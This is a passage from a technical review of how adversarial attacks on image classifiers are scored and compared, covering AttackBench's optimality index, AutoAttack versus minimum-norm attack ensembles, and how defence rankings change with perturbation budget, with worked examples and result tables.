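Let c be the model's clean accuracy, and let E again be the budget at which the attack frontier reaches zero robust accuracy. An attack that found nothing within E would leave accuracy at c over the whole range, so the area under its robustness curve would be c × E. A better attack has a smaller area, and the difference is the amount of accuracy it removes. The optimality index divides that amount by what the frontier removes:

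index = (c × E − area for the attack) / (c × E − area for the frontier)

An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1, and one that finds no adversarial examples below E scores 0. The original paper prints the first factor as robust accuracy at E, but its explanation refers to clean accuracy, which Scionis and colleagues use in their 2026 restatement.

Since the area is the mean distance with everything above E counted as E, the index can also be written image by image. With d(x) as the attack's distance and d*(x) as the frontier's,

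index = Σ max(E − d(x), 0) / Σ (E − d*(x))

where both sums run over the correctly classified images. On each image, an attack earns credit for the amount by which its distance falls short of E.

Suppose attack P finds distances of 1, 1, 10 and 10 on four images, and attack R finds 3, 3, 3 and 9. Clean accuracy is 100%. The frontier distances are 1, 1, 3 and 9, so E is 9.

| Image | P's distance | R's distance | P's credit | R's credit | Frontier's credit |
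|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 16 | 18 | 22 |

P leads at budgets from 1 up to 3, and R leads from 3 up to 10. The index ranks R first, with a score of 18/22, or 0.82, compared with 16/22, or 0.73, for P.

Easier images can add more to an attack's score, because the most an attack can score on an image is E − d*(x). An image that requires a large perturbation under every attack therefore adds little to any attack's score. The hardest image, here the fourth, adds nothing because its d*(x) sets E.

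AttackBench computes this score for each network and ranks attacks by the plain average over networks. These are the leaders, with scores as percentages:

| Norm | First on CIFAR-10 | Score | First on ImageNet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4 | σ-zero | 99.8 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2 | Auto-PGD | 98.0 |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9 | DDN | 98.6 |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD, targeted | 97.6 | Auto-PGD, targeted | 99.2 |

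σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN are minimum-norm attacks. Auto-PGD is a fixed-budget attack, so it led two of the four norms on ImageNet despite having to divide its queries among ten runs. No attack reaches 100, which means that even the leaders miss some smaller perturbations that other attacks find.

Cinà and colleagues noticed that nearly all the leading attacks rescale or project the gradient so that its magnitude does not set the step length, and that no first-placed attack uses a fixed step size. This fits the earlier evidence on step sizes, but comparing finished attacks is not a controlled test of either choice. BIM, which dates from 2016, still came third in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 with a score of 94.6.

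### Where success rate and index disagree

AttackBench also reports each attack's success rate with no limit on perturbation size. A correctly working attack should then succeed on every image, so this rate measures reliability more than strength. Of the 20 attacks ranked in the top five for each norm on CIFAR-10, 11 have a success rate of 100%, and the index scores of those 11 range from 66.7 to 98.4.

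Some pairs rank in opposite orders on the two measures. In ℓ0 on CIFAR-10, PGD-ℓ0 succeeds on 100% of images and has an index of 66.7, while FMN succeeds on 98.7% and has an index of 85.3. The results for individual networks do not support the explanation that the two attacks' curves cross, with FMN ahead at small budgets and PGD-ℓ0 ahead at large ones. Each table cell gives the success rate and then the index.

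| CIFAR-10 network | PGD-ℓ0 | FMN | VFGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100%, 51.0 | 100%, 87.5 | 98.7%, 66.9 |
| Certified defence | 100%, 86.9 | 93.6%, 84.5 | 98.0%, 94.3 |
| Trained for unfamiliar attacks | 100%, 42.6 | 100%, 83.4 | 100%, 74.2 |
| Obfuscated gradients | 100%, 91.0 | 100%, 92.8 | 86.7%, 87.5 |
| Trained on generated images | 100%, 61.8 | 100%, 78.4 | 88.8%, 78.2 |
| Average | 100%, 66.7 | 98.7%, 85.3 | 94.4%, 80.2 |

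FMN fails only against the certified defence, where PGD-ℓ0 has both a higher success rate and a higher index. On the other four networks, the two attacks have equal success rates and FMN has the higher index. The two measures never rank the attacks in opposite orders on any single network, so the contradiction comes entirely from averaging across networks.

VFGA, a fast attack that stops early, gives better evidence of a crossing. On the undefended network, it has a higher index than PGD-ℓ0 (66.9 against 51.0) but a lower success rate (98.7% against 100%). The higher index means a smaller area, so VFGA must be ahead at some budget below E. PGD-ℓ0 eventually breaks more images, so it must be ahead at some larger budget, and the two curves cross. The same argument applies to the certified network and to the one trained on generated images.

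The contrast is wider on ImageNet, where VFGA succeeds on only 63.6% of images but has an index of 71.2, while PDPGD succeeds on all of them but has an index of 53.6. VFGA's index can exceed its success rate if it fails mostly on hard images, because those images carry little weight. PDPGD can succeed on every image and still have a low index if its perturbations are close to E or larger.

The ImageNet scores need more caution than the CIFAR-10 ones because they are averages over four networks and because some published scores do not follow from the formula. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network in ℓ2, the TorchAttacks version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward pass. It was counted as successful on 5.2% of the images, presumably those the network already misclassified. An attack that finds no adversarial perturbations should score 0, but the table gives this one 66.2.

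Whatever caused this may have inflated other scores for attacks that fail often, and VFGA fails on more than a third of the ImageNet images. The crossing on the undefended CIFAR-10 network is more reliable, because VFGA fails on only 1.3% of the images there, too few to explain a lead of 16 points. Readers could check the ImageNet scores by recomputing them from the distances that AttackBench stores for every image.

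### How much the choice of networks matters

Averaging over networks is meant to stop an attack from ranking first because it suits one particular model. With only five networks, though, one of them can decide the order. These are the scores of four attacks in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, with the averages recalculated in the last column to leave out the network with obfuscated gradients:

| Attack and library | Undefended | Certified | Unfamiliar attacks | Obfuscated | Generated images | Average | Average without obfuscated |
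|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, FoolBox | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 | 95.3 |
| Auto-PGD, original | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| ALMA, AdvLib | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 | 85.7 |
| FAB, AdvLib | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 | 94.0 |

FAB's average is 17.5 points below Auto-PGD's over all five networks, but 1.1 points above it when the network with obfuscated gradients is excluded. DDN and Auto-PGD tie on average over all five, but Auto-PGD is almost ten points ahead on that network and DDN is ahead on the other four. FAB is therefore a poor choice when an evaluator expects obfuscated gradients, but there is little reason to avoid it when testing an ordinary adversarially trained network.

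FAB's result on the obfuscated network is also the clearest example of how uninformative a success rate can be when perturbation size is unlimited. FAB fooled the network on 98.2% of the images, but almost always with perturbations too large to earn any credit.

### The same attack in different libraries

Two studies can also rank attacks differently because they ran different code. Cinà and colleagues found large gaps between implementations of the same attack:

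| Attack | Norm and data | Better implementation | Worse implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | original, 90.9 | ART, 25.6 |
| BIM | ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | FoolBox, 88.3 | ART, 22.6 |
| Auto-PGD | ℓ2, ImageNet | AdvLib, 95.9 | original, 36.2 |
| Auto-PGD | ℓ∞, ImageNet | AdvLib, 97.0 | original, 39.1 |

Such gaps between implementations can reverse a ranking without any change of budget. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, FoolBox's version of the Elastic-net Attack scores 70. Auto-PGD's original code scores higher than that, but ART's version of Auto-PGD scores lower. When both attacks come from ART, the Elastic-net Attack scores 53.3 and Auto-PGD scores 25.6.

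Cinà and colleagues attribute the first gap to the number of random starts, which is five by default in ART and one in the original code. The extra starts use up queries that the search needs for other budgets, although restarts usually help, as the earlier figures for FAB showed. If each start takes 200 queries, the limit of 2,000 lets the search try all ten budgets with one start each, but only two budgets with five starts each. In ℓ1 those two would be 10 and then either 5 or 20, so an image that needs a perturbation of size 2 would end up with a distance of 5. A study at a single fixed budget, with enough queries for all five starts, would not penalise ART in this way.

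The restarts may not be the whole explanation. The paper's tables list the original code as APGD-ℓ1, a version that APGD's inventors adapted to the ℓ1 norm, and list ART's as APGD, so the algorithms may differ too. ART's version also trails the original code by much less in ℓ∞, where it scores 77.5 against 97.5. In their 2025 follow-up, Cinà and colleagues credit the score of 90.9 to AdvLib, but the scores for individual networks match those of the original code, and AdvLib's version averages about 81.

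On ImageNet, the original code does badly. Its default loss is cross-entropy, while AdvLib's is the difference of logits ratio. Cinà and colleagues report this difference but no test that swaps the losses, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that it isn't enough to explain a gap of nearly 60 points. On CIFAR-10, the two versions are close in both norms, with the original slightly ahead (92.9 against 90.8 in ℓ2 and 97.5 against 96.2 in ℓ∞). For ImageNet in ℓ2, their results table groups the two versions as giving similar results, which contradicts the text.

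Some differences between implementations concern only the number of queries per step. Certain versions of FAB and Carlini–Wagner compute the gradients of two class scores separately, although a single backward pass through the difference between the scores would be enough. Each step then takes three queries instead of two, which reduces the number of steps within the query limit from 1,000 to about 667.

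The TorchAttacks version of Auto-PGD stopped after one forward pass in the main experiments, which used batches of 128 images. When it attacked one image at a time, it worked normally and scored 98.5 in ℓ∞, performing about as well as the original and AdvLib versions. An evaluator's results for the same code could therefore depend heavily on the batch size.

Three other implementations crashed under particular conditions. For example, FoolBox's ℓ0 version of FMN could fail with an indexing error. Cinà, Rony and Pintor warn on the project's website that such faults may have inflated published results.

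An evaluator can easily distinguish a software effect from a real crossing of two attacks' curves by changing one thing at a time. The curves cross if the attacks' order reverses when only the budget changes, while a reversal when only the library changes is caused by the code. Comparing two published papers usually changes both the budget and the library, along with the networks and the query limit.

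### When a new attack reorders the old ones

A new attack can reorder the old ones by shortening the range, as with the areas of A and B earlier. Suppose we add a third attack, S, that finds distances of 20, 20, 20 and 4. It is much worse than P and R on the first three images and better than both on the fourth. The frontier distances become 1, 1, 3 and 4, and E falls from 9 to 4.

| Attack | Index before S joins (E = 9) | Credit after S joins (E = 4) | Index after S joins |
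|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.73 | 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 6 | 0.86 |
| R | 0.82 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 0.43 |
| S | | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |

P is now far ahead because the shorter range keeps all the budgets at which P leads and removes most of those at which R leads. S itself scores 0 even though it found the smallest perturbation on the hardest image, because that image sets E and so adds nothing to any attack's score.

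If the evaluator had kept E at 9, the frontier's total credit would have risen to 27, and P, R and S would have scored 0.59, 0.67 and 0.19. R would have stayed ahead of P, and S would have received some credit for its one good result. On a single network, a new attack can reorder the old ones only by changing E, because otherwise all their scores shrink by the same factor.

Adding a new attack can reorder the existing ones when scores are averaged over several networks, even if every E stays the same. Suppose U scores 0.9 and 0.5 on two networks and V scores 0.6 and 0.75, so U ranks higher with an average of 0.70 against V's 0.675. If the new attack raises the frontier's credit on the first network by half, U's score there drops to 0.6 and V's to 0.4. V then ranks higher, with an average of 0.575 against U's 0.55.

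A very hard image instead lengthens the range, which brings the scores closer together. Without S, but with a fifth image on which P and R both need a perturbation of size 1,000, P scores 0.998 and R scores 0.999. As E grows, the index approaches the attack's unlimited success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images it breaks at any perturbation size.

Cinà and colleagues intend part of this effect. They argue that a robust network is harder to attack, so a shortfall of a given size should lower an attack's score less there. However, E depends on the hardest image, not on how robust the network is on typical ones. One extreme image compresses the scores of all reliable attacks on a network towards 1, so that network has little influence on their average ranking compared with a network whose range is short and whose scores are more spread out.

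It isn't clear how often the hardest image affects the ranking. σ-zero's 13-point lead in ℓ0 on CIFAR-10 probably doesn't depend on it, but the order of DDN, the two forms of Auto-PGD and PDGD in ℓ2 might, since all four score between 91.7 and 92.9. Recomputing the index without the hardest 1% of images would test this, and it would take little compute because it needs only the stored distances.

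### The case for scoring against a pool

The main argument for the index is that nobody knows the true smallest perturbations. If an attack's median is 0.3, that could be close to the best possible result, or 0.1 could have been achievable. The frontier gives a reference point. Cinà and colleagues point out that theirs combines more than 100 implementations, whereas earlier studies normally compared fewer than ten attacks and did not combine them. The index also adjusts for clean accuracy, so its scores can be averaged across networks, while areas alone cannot.

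Adding an attack to AttackBench takes little computation because the earlier attacks don't have to be rerun. The new attack's developers run it on the benchmark's networks and submit the distances. The benchmark then lowers the frontier wherever the new attack did better and recomputes every attack's score. Scores based on Sheatsley and colleagues' Pareto Ensemble Attack also depend on which attacks are in the pool.

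Even a large pool of attacks can give a poor reference point. Many of the 102 implementations are versions of the same 20 attacks, and all of them use gradients. If a defence defeats gradient-based search in general, the frontier may be far from the true minimum, and a score near 100 would mean only that an attack did about as well as other gradient-based attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their own pool, which is also entirely gradient-based, has this limit and does not faithfully evaluate defences with obfuscated gradients.

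Every score is also provisional, because Cinà and colleagues update the leaderboard as new attacks arrive. In 2025 they named σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD as the attacks that consistently did best. Scores are comparable only when they are computed from the same pool of attacks, so a quoted score needs a date.

Fixing the pool of attacks would keep scores comparable over time, and Scionis and colleagues do fix the set of networks they use to rank defences. A new attack that beat a fixed frontier would exceed the scale's maximum of 1, but its score would show directly that it had found smaller perturbations than the whole pool.

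## AutoAttack against ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

AttackBench scores attacks one at a time, but evaluators usually run several together, because one attack may succeed on an image where another fails. The standard combination is AutoAttack, which reports robust accuracy at one budget. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues compared it with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks on 13 models. In ℓ∞, their largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on five models when compared at the reference budget, and on ten when compared by the optimality index, which covers the whole robustness curve.

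### Four attacks at one budget

AutoAttack comes from Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs four attacks in a fixed order, and each one receives only the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with the difference of logits ratio as its loss, for 100 steps each.
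3. FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes, for 100 steps each.
4. Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it. Its result is therefore one point on the attack frontier of those four attacks.

The second loss is there because cross-entropy can fail. Multiplying all of a model's raw class scores (its logits) by 100 leaves every label the same, but it can push the model's confidence so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The difference of logits ratio avoids this by dividing one difference between scores by another. Let z_y be the score of the correct class, z_t the score of the target class, and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, and so on all the scores from highest to lowest. The targeted loss is then

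loss = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Suppose the scores are 10, 8, 4 and 2, with the first class correct and the second the target. The loss is −2/7, and multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/700, which is the same.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, and by more than ten percentage points for 13. The results for one defence with discontinuous output show why they combined different kinds of attack. FAB failed on every image the model classified correctly, leaving accuracy at 79.3%, while the two forms of Auto-PGD reduced it to 40.0% and 32.3%. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, reduced it to 20.4%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%.

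On ordinary adversarially trained models, the last two attacks contribute almost nothing. In *Less is More*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) added the four attacks one by one at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table compares an adversarially trained network with one that obfuscates its gradients.

| Attacks run | Success, adversarially trained | Queries per image | Success, obfuscated | Queries per image |
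|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| + targeted Auto-PGD | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On the first network, FAB and Square Attack used more than three quarters of the queries without breaking another image. On the second, Square Attack added 10.9 points. An image that survives all four attacks takes nearly 10,000 queries, about half of them for Square Attack, so AutoAttack needs more queries on more robust models.

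In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard of defences. They took the leaderboard's perturbation budgets, such as 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10, from earlier papers, where they were chosen to avoid changing what the image shows. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argued that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images.

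Evaluators can also run AutoAttack at other budgets. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, used several ℓ∞ budgets on 1,024 images.

### Building an ensemble greedily

Scionis and colleagues started from a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, not all of which support every norm. Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021) introduced one of them, FMN, in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. FMN is designed to work in all four norms and is one of the attacks that adjust a working radius for each image. Scionis and colleagues added the same kind of adjustment to Auto-PGD and called the result APGDmin. It looks for a small perturbation in one run, whereas AttackBench had to repeat Auto-PGD at up to ten budgets.

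The pool contains an ordinary run of each attack, nine runs aimed at different wrong classes and, for most attacks, five runs from random starting points. Each run takes up to 500 steps, or 1,000 queries. The perturbation distance was recorded every ten queries, so the result of a shorter run could be worked out without running the attack again.

Running the whole pool would be too expensive for routine use. In ℓ∞ it has four base attacks, counting APGDmin once for each of its two losses, with 15 runs each, or about 60,000 queries per image. The greedy procedure chooses a cheaper subset. It starts with no attacks and at each step either adds a run or extends one it has already chosen, in multiples of 100 queries. It picks the option with the highest value of

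(increase in the average optimality index) / (additional queries)

and stops when it has spent the query budget or no option raises the index.

Suppose that, with 100 queries each, attack K reaches an average index of 0.80 and attack L reaches 0.70. The procedure picks K first. Another 100 queries for K would raise the index to 0.84, but spending them on L would raise it to 0.90, because L does well on images where K does badly. The procedure therefore adds L next.

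This may explain why none of the ℓ2 ensembles includes DDN, even though it leads AttackBench's ℓ2 ranking on both data sets. About half of the 12,000 queries in the largest ℓ2 ensemble go to another minimum-norm attack, PDGD. In ℓ∞, 7,500 of the 12,000 queries go to APGDmin, an adaptation of AutoAttack's main component.

Scionis and colleagues built ensembles that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, with each larger ensemble extending the previous one. They chose the allocations on 17 adversarially trained models and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model. The average index differed by less than 0.4 points between the two groups of models in every norm, so the allocations were not overfitted to the 17 models.

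### Five models or ten

The next table compares the 12,000-query ensemble with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. Scionis and colleagues count ties as successes for the ensemble, but the table shows ties in their own columns.

| Norm | Reference budget: ensemble ahead | Tie | AutoAttack ahead | Index: ensemble ahead | Tie | AutoAttack ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
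| ℓ2 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 3 |

With ties counted as successes, the ensemble succeeds in ℓ1 on 10 of 13 models at the reference budget and on all 13 by index. In ℓ2, it succeeds on all 13 at the reference budget and on 12 by index. The two measures disagree most in ℓ∞, where the ensemble succeeds on 5 models at the reference budget, four of them ties, and on 10 by index.

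Five models have AutoAttack ahead at the reference budget and the ensemble ahead by index. One is the ImageNet model labelled I3:

| Attack on I3 in ℓ∞ | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Optimality index |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 53.9% | 98.31 |
| Ensemble, 4,000 queries | 54.1% | 98.53 |
| Ensemble, 8,000 queries | 54.1% | 99.00 |
| Ensemble, 12,000 queries | 54.1% | 99.12 |

At 4/255, 539 of 1,000 images survive AutoAttack and 541 survive the ensemble, so AutoAttack looks slightly stronger. By the index, the ensemble is stronger by 0.81 points. Tripling the ensemble's queries breaks no more images at 4/255, but it finds smaller perturbations that improve the ensemble's results at other budgets. If AutoAttack's robustness curve is accurate, the two curves must cross, because AutoAttack leaves fewer images unbroken at 4/255 but has the larger area under its curve.

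The ensemble's lead is also small. The index divides the difference in area by the amount of accuracy that the frontier removes over the range, which is always less than the length of the range. A gap of 0.81 points in the index therefore means that the ensemble leads by an average of less than 0.81 percentage points of accuracy, or about eight images, across all budgets in the range.

AutoAttack's lead of two images is too small to establish that it is stronger. Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack with and without random starts, and with and without averaging over random transformations. On their three adversarially trained networks, these changes moved its ℓ∞ success rate by up to two images in 1,000. AutoAttack leads by one or two images in each of the five contradictory cases.

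The contradiction disappears if we treat gaps of two images or fewer as ties. The two attacks then tie at the reference budget on ten of the 13 models, and the ensemble has the higher index on all ten. On the other three, AutoAttack leads by five to nine images and also has the higher index. The counts of five and ten differ so much mainly because the first treats a one-image lead as a defeat.

### Does the index favour the ensembles?

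The greedy procedure maximised the index, so the ensembles should do best on that measure. Scionis and colleagues note that comparing accuracy at the reference budget favours AutoAttack for a similar reason. Testing on new models guards against overfitting to particular networks, but it does not remove either advantage. A fairer test at 8/255 would build an ensemble from the same pool to minimise accuracy at that budget. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) had already built ensembles automatically from AutoAttack's components, using what Scionis and colleagues describe as a greedy search at one fixed ε.

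The frontier also comes from their own pool, which does not include AutoAttack. The pool affects the absolute scores more than the counts of models, because it can change the order of two attacks on one model only by changing E, the end of the range.

A more serious problem is that AutoAttack's curve consists of straight lines between ten measured budgets. Where the true curve is convex, falling steeply and then levelling off, a straight line lies above it, so it overstates the accuracy left after the attack and makes AutoAttack look weaker. For example, if accuracy decays exponentially from 20% to 10% between two budgets, its true average over that interval is 14.4%, but the straight line gives 15%. Where the true curve is concave, the line understates the accuracy and makes AutoAttack look stronger.

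In ℓ∞, the ensemble has the higher index on ten models, but on six of them its lead is less than 0.4 points, so an interpolation error of 0.6 points might alone account for it. The error can't be that large everywhere, though. AutoAttack scores about 99.55 on two of the ImageNet models and 99.99 on one CIFAR-10 model in ℓ2, which leaves little room for a loss from interpolation unless concave stretches cancelled it out. Evaluators could determine whether interpolation explains the leads, without running new attacks, by reading the ensemble's accuracy at the same ten budgets, joining those points with straight lines too, and recomputing both scores.

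The ℓ2 results are much less exposed to this problem. On I3, the ensemble's index is 98.42 and AutoAttack's is 93.67, a gap several times larger than any in ℓ∞. The ensemble also does better on robust accuracy at the reference budget, which needs no interpolation. Robust accuracy is 15.5% under the ensemble and 20.3% under AutoAttack, a difference of 48 images.

### Unequal numbers of queries

The ensembles use a fixed number of queries on every image, because a minimum-norm attack keeps shrinking a perturbation after it succeeds. AutoAttack stops working on an image once it breaks it. On the held-out models at the reference budget, it averaged from 219 to 3,682 queries in ℓ1, from 372 to 7,006 in ℓ2 and from 192 to 6,691 in ℓ∞, so the 12,000-query ensemble always used more on average. The smaller ensembles show how much the extra queries matter. Each cell gives the number of held-out models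 on which the ensembles with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack.

| Norm | At the reference budget | By optimality index |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2, 7, 10 | 8, 12, 13 |
| ℓ2 | 13, 13, 13 | 12, 12, 12 |
| ℓ∞ | 4, 5, 5 | 9, 10, 10 |

In ℓ1, the ranking at the reference budget depends heavily on how many queries the ensemble is allowed. AutoAttack is ahead on 11 of the 13 models when the ensemble is allowed 4,000 queries, but on only three when it is allowed 12,000. The higher limit is more than three times the number of queries AutoAttack used on any of these models. Calling the ensemble stronger in ℓ1 without stating its query limit would be misleading.

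Extra queries don't explain the disagreement in ℓ∞, which already appears when the ensemble uses 4,000 queries, fewer than AutoAttack used on ten of the 13 models. On I3, AutoAttack used 5,347 queries per image and the smallest ensemble used 4,000, but AutoAttack was still ahead at 4/255 and the ensemble was still ahead by index.

The comparison of query counts reverses for a full curve, because AutoAttack needs a separate run at each budget. If its ten budgets are spread evenly over the curve, about half of the images survive on average, and the ten runs together use roughly 50,000 queries per image, about four times as many as the largest ensemble.

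### Defences that defeat gradients

The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so the ensembles are unreliable against obfuscated gradients and, as Scionis and colleagues also concede, against defences with non-differentiable parts. All 30 of their models were adversarially trained, so their results don't show how large the error could be on such defences. AutoAttack without Square Attack missed 10.9% of the images on Melis and colleagues' obfuscated network, and a gradient-based ensemble could miss a similar share.

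The pool could include black-box attacks once evaluators agree on how to count their queries, because the method needs only a distance for each image. Scionis and colleagues note that the query limit excludes the computation used to build the frontier, which required running every attack on the reference models in advance. Someone who uses a finished ensemble doesn't have to repeat that step.

As of early October 2026, no replication of the comparison or published reply to it seems to have appeared.

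### Choosing between them

AutoAttack is the better choice for questions about a single ℓ∞ budget, such as how many images survive at 8/255. It did at least about as well as the ensemble on every held-out model, usually with less than half the computation of the largest ensemble. It also includes Square Attack, which gives some protection against obfuscated gradients. On ordinary adversarially trained models, AutoAttack's first two attacks alone give nearly the same result with far fewer queries.

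In ℓ2, the ensemble is preferable even at one budget, because with only 4,000 queries it matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models. Croce and colleagues promised to replace AutoAttack on their leaderboard if another standardised attack without parameters to tune consistently beat it on many models with similar computation. The ℓ∞ ensemble does not meet this condition, but the ℓ2 ensemble comes close. It needed less computation than AutoAttack on seven of the 13 models and more on the other six, all of which had low robust accuracy.

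The ensemble is better for measuring the whole curve in all three norms, because one run covers every budget. In ℓ∞, its advantages are mainly less computation and more complete results, since the differences in strength are so small. An evaluator who suspects gradient obfuscation should add Square Attack at a few budgets and count an image as broken if either method breaks it.

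## Defence rankings that change with the budget

Rankings of defended models also depend on the budget. One model may resist small perturbations better while another resists large ones better, so their curves can cross even if every measurement is exact, unlike the curves of two attacks on one model.

### TRADES and PGD training

Dong and colleagues gave an early example in 2019. They attacked two CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. One used PGD training, which fits a network to images that PGD has already perturbed. The other used TRADES, which fits a network to clean images and adds a penalty whenever a perturbation changes the network's output. Under white-box attack, the TRADES network was more accurate at ε = 0.05, but the PGD-trained network was more accurate at 0.15.

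The two networks' clean accuracies imply that their ranking also reverses at a smaller budget. The last column below comes from a late-2020 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, which probably lists the same two networks, since the clean accuracies agree to within 0.2 points.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 under BIM | Accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.3% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
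| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 53.1% |

PGD training leads by 2.4 points on clean images but trails by 8.5 points at 8/255 under BIM. The measured curves therefore cross at least twice, once below 8/255 and once between 0.05 and 0.15. Crossings at small budgets are probably common, because robustness tends to reduce clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues found that every model in their collection with high robustness at 8/255 was noticeably less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network.

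Convex and RSE, two other defences from the same experiments, swap ranks by a wider margin. RSE has a clean accuracy of 86.1%, against 66.3% for Convex, which was trained for a budget of only 2/255. Under BIM at 8/255, RSE's accuracy falls to 23.5% and Convex's to 34.3%. By median distance, RSE still looks slightly more robust (0.018 against 0.016).

### Five training methods at three budgets

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert examined such crossings systematically in 2020. They looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences. Twelve reported results at only one budget, five used a few budgets, and five considered the whole range.

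Risse and colleagues then drew robustness curves for published models on six data sets, using PGD in ℓ∞ and the Carlini–Wagner attack in ℓ2. The table gives the robust accuracy of five small CIFAR-10 networks in ℓ∞. Margin training pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
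| Provable | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin and adversarial | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin, for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first of the four defences at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. It is last by only about one point, but it goes from leading provable training by 5 points at 1/255 to trailing it by 19 at 8/255, on a test set of 10,000 images.

One possible cause of such crossings is overfitting to the training budget. If a method moves the decision boundary just beyond ε for every training image, the model scores well at ε but may fail at slightly larger budgets. Risse and colleagues illustrated this with two classifiers on a constructed data set. The one with a smooth boundary fails on half of the points at both ε and 2ε, while the one with a winding boundary makes no errors at ε but fails on every point at 2ε. They also found curves that bend near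 the training budget on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which could be a sign of the same problem.

The ranking of two classifiers can change with the budget in one norm but not in another, even when both are linear. The formulas of Göpfert and colleagues show that changing the norm multiplies a linear classifier's distances from inputs to the decision boundary by a constant that depends on its weights. Suppose one classifier has weights (1, 0) and ℓ2 distances of 1 and 3 for two inputs, while another has weights (1, 1) and ℓ2 distances of 1.2 and 2. The second is more robust at a budget of 1.1, and the first is more robust at 2.5. In ℓ∞, the first classifier's distances stay at 1 and 3, but the second's shrink to 0.85 and 1.41, so the first is at least as robust at every budget.

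Risse and colleagues recommended robustness curves as the standard tool for comparing classifiers. They also advised researchers to choose budgets to suit the data. The smallest ℓ∞ distance they measured between images of different classes is 0.88 on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a set of German traffic signs. A budget of 0.3 is therefore reasonable for MNIST, but on the traffic signs it would let an attacker turn one real image into another of a different class.

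Perfect robustness is impossible once the budget reaches half of these distances. If two CIFAR-10 images of different classes are 0.27 apart, the image midway between them is within 0.135 of both, and any label the model gives it is wrong for at least one of them. The PGD-trained network leads TRADES at 0.15, which is above this limit, but few pairs of images are likely to be that close, so the limit alone does not explain the crossing. A stronger reason to discount the lead is that 0.15 is almost five times the budget used to train both networks.

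### Thirty defences at ten budgets

In the largest recent test, Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. Across these budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2 attacks, and all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two under ℓ∞ attacks.

These counts depend on how wide the range of budgets is. Near a budget of zero, the models rank mostly by clean accuracy, and at very large budgets their scores differ by only a few images. Some of the rank changes may therefore come from budgets that nobody would use to choose a defence.

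Comparing ranks at the standard budget with ranks over the whole curve is more useful. Scionis and colleagues summarise the curve with an index, explained below, that is higher for more robust models. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models in ℓ2, with ranks out of 20.

| Model | Norm used in training | AutoAttack accuracy at 0.5 | Rank | Index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | ℓ2 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0 | 1 |
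| C19 | ℓ∞ | 71.1% | 4 | 59.5 | 8 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9 | 3 |
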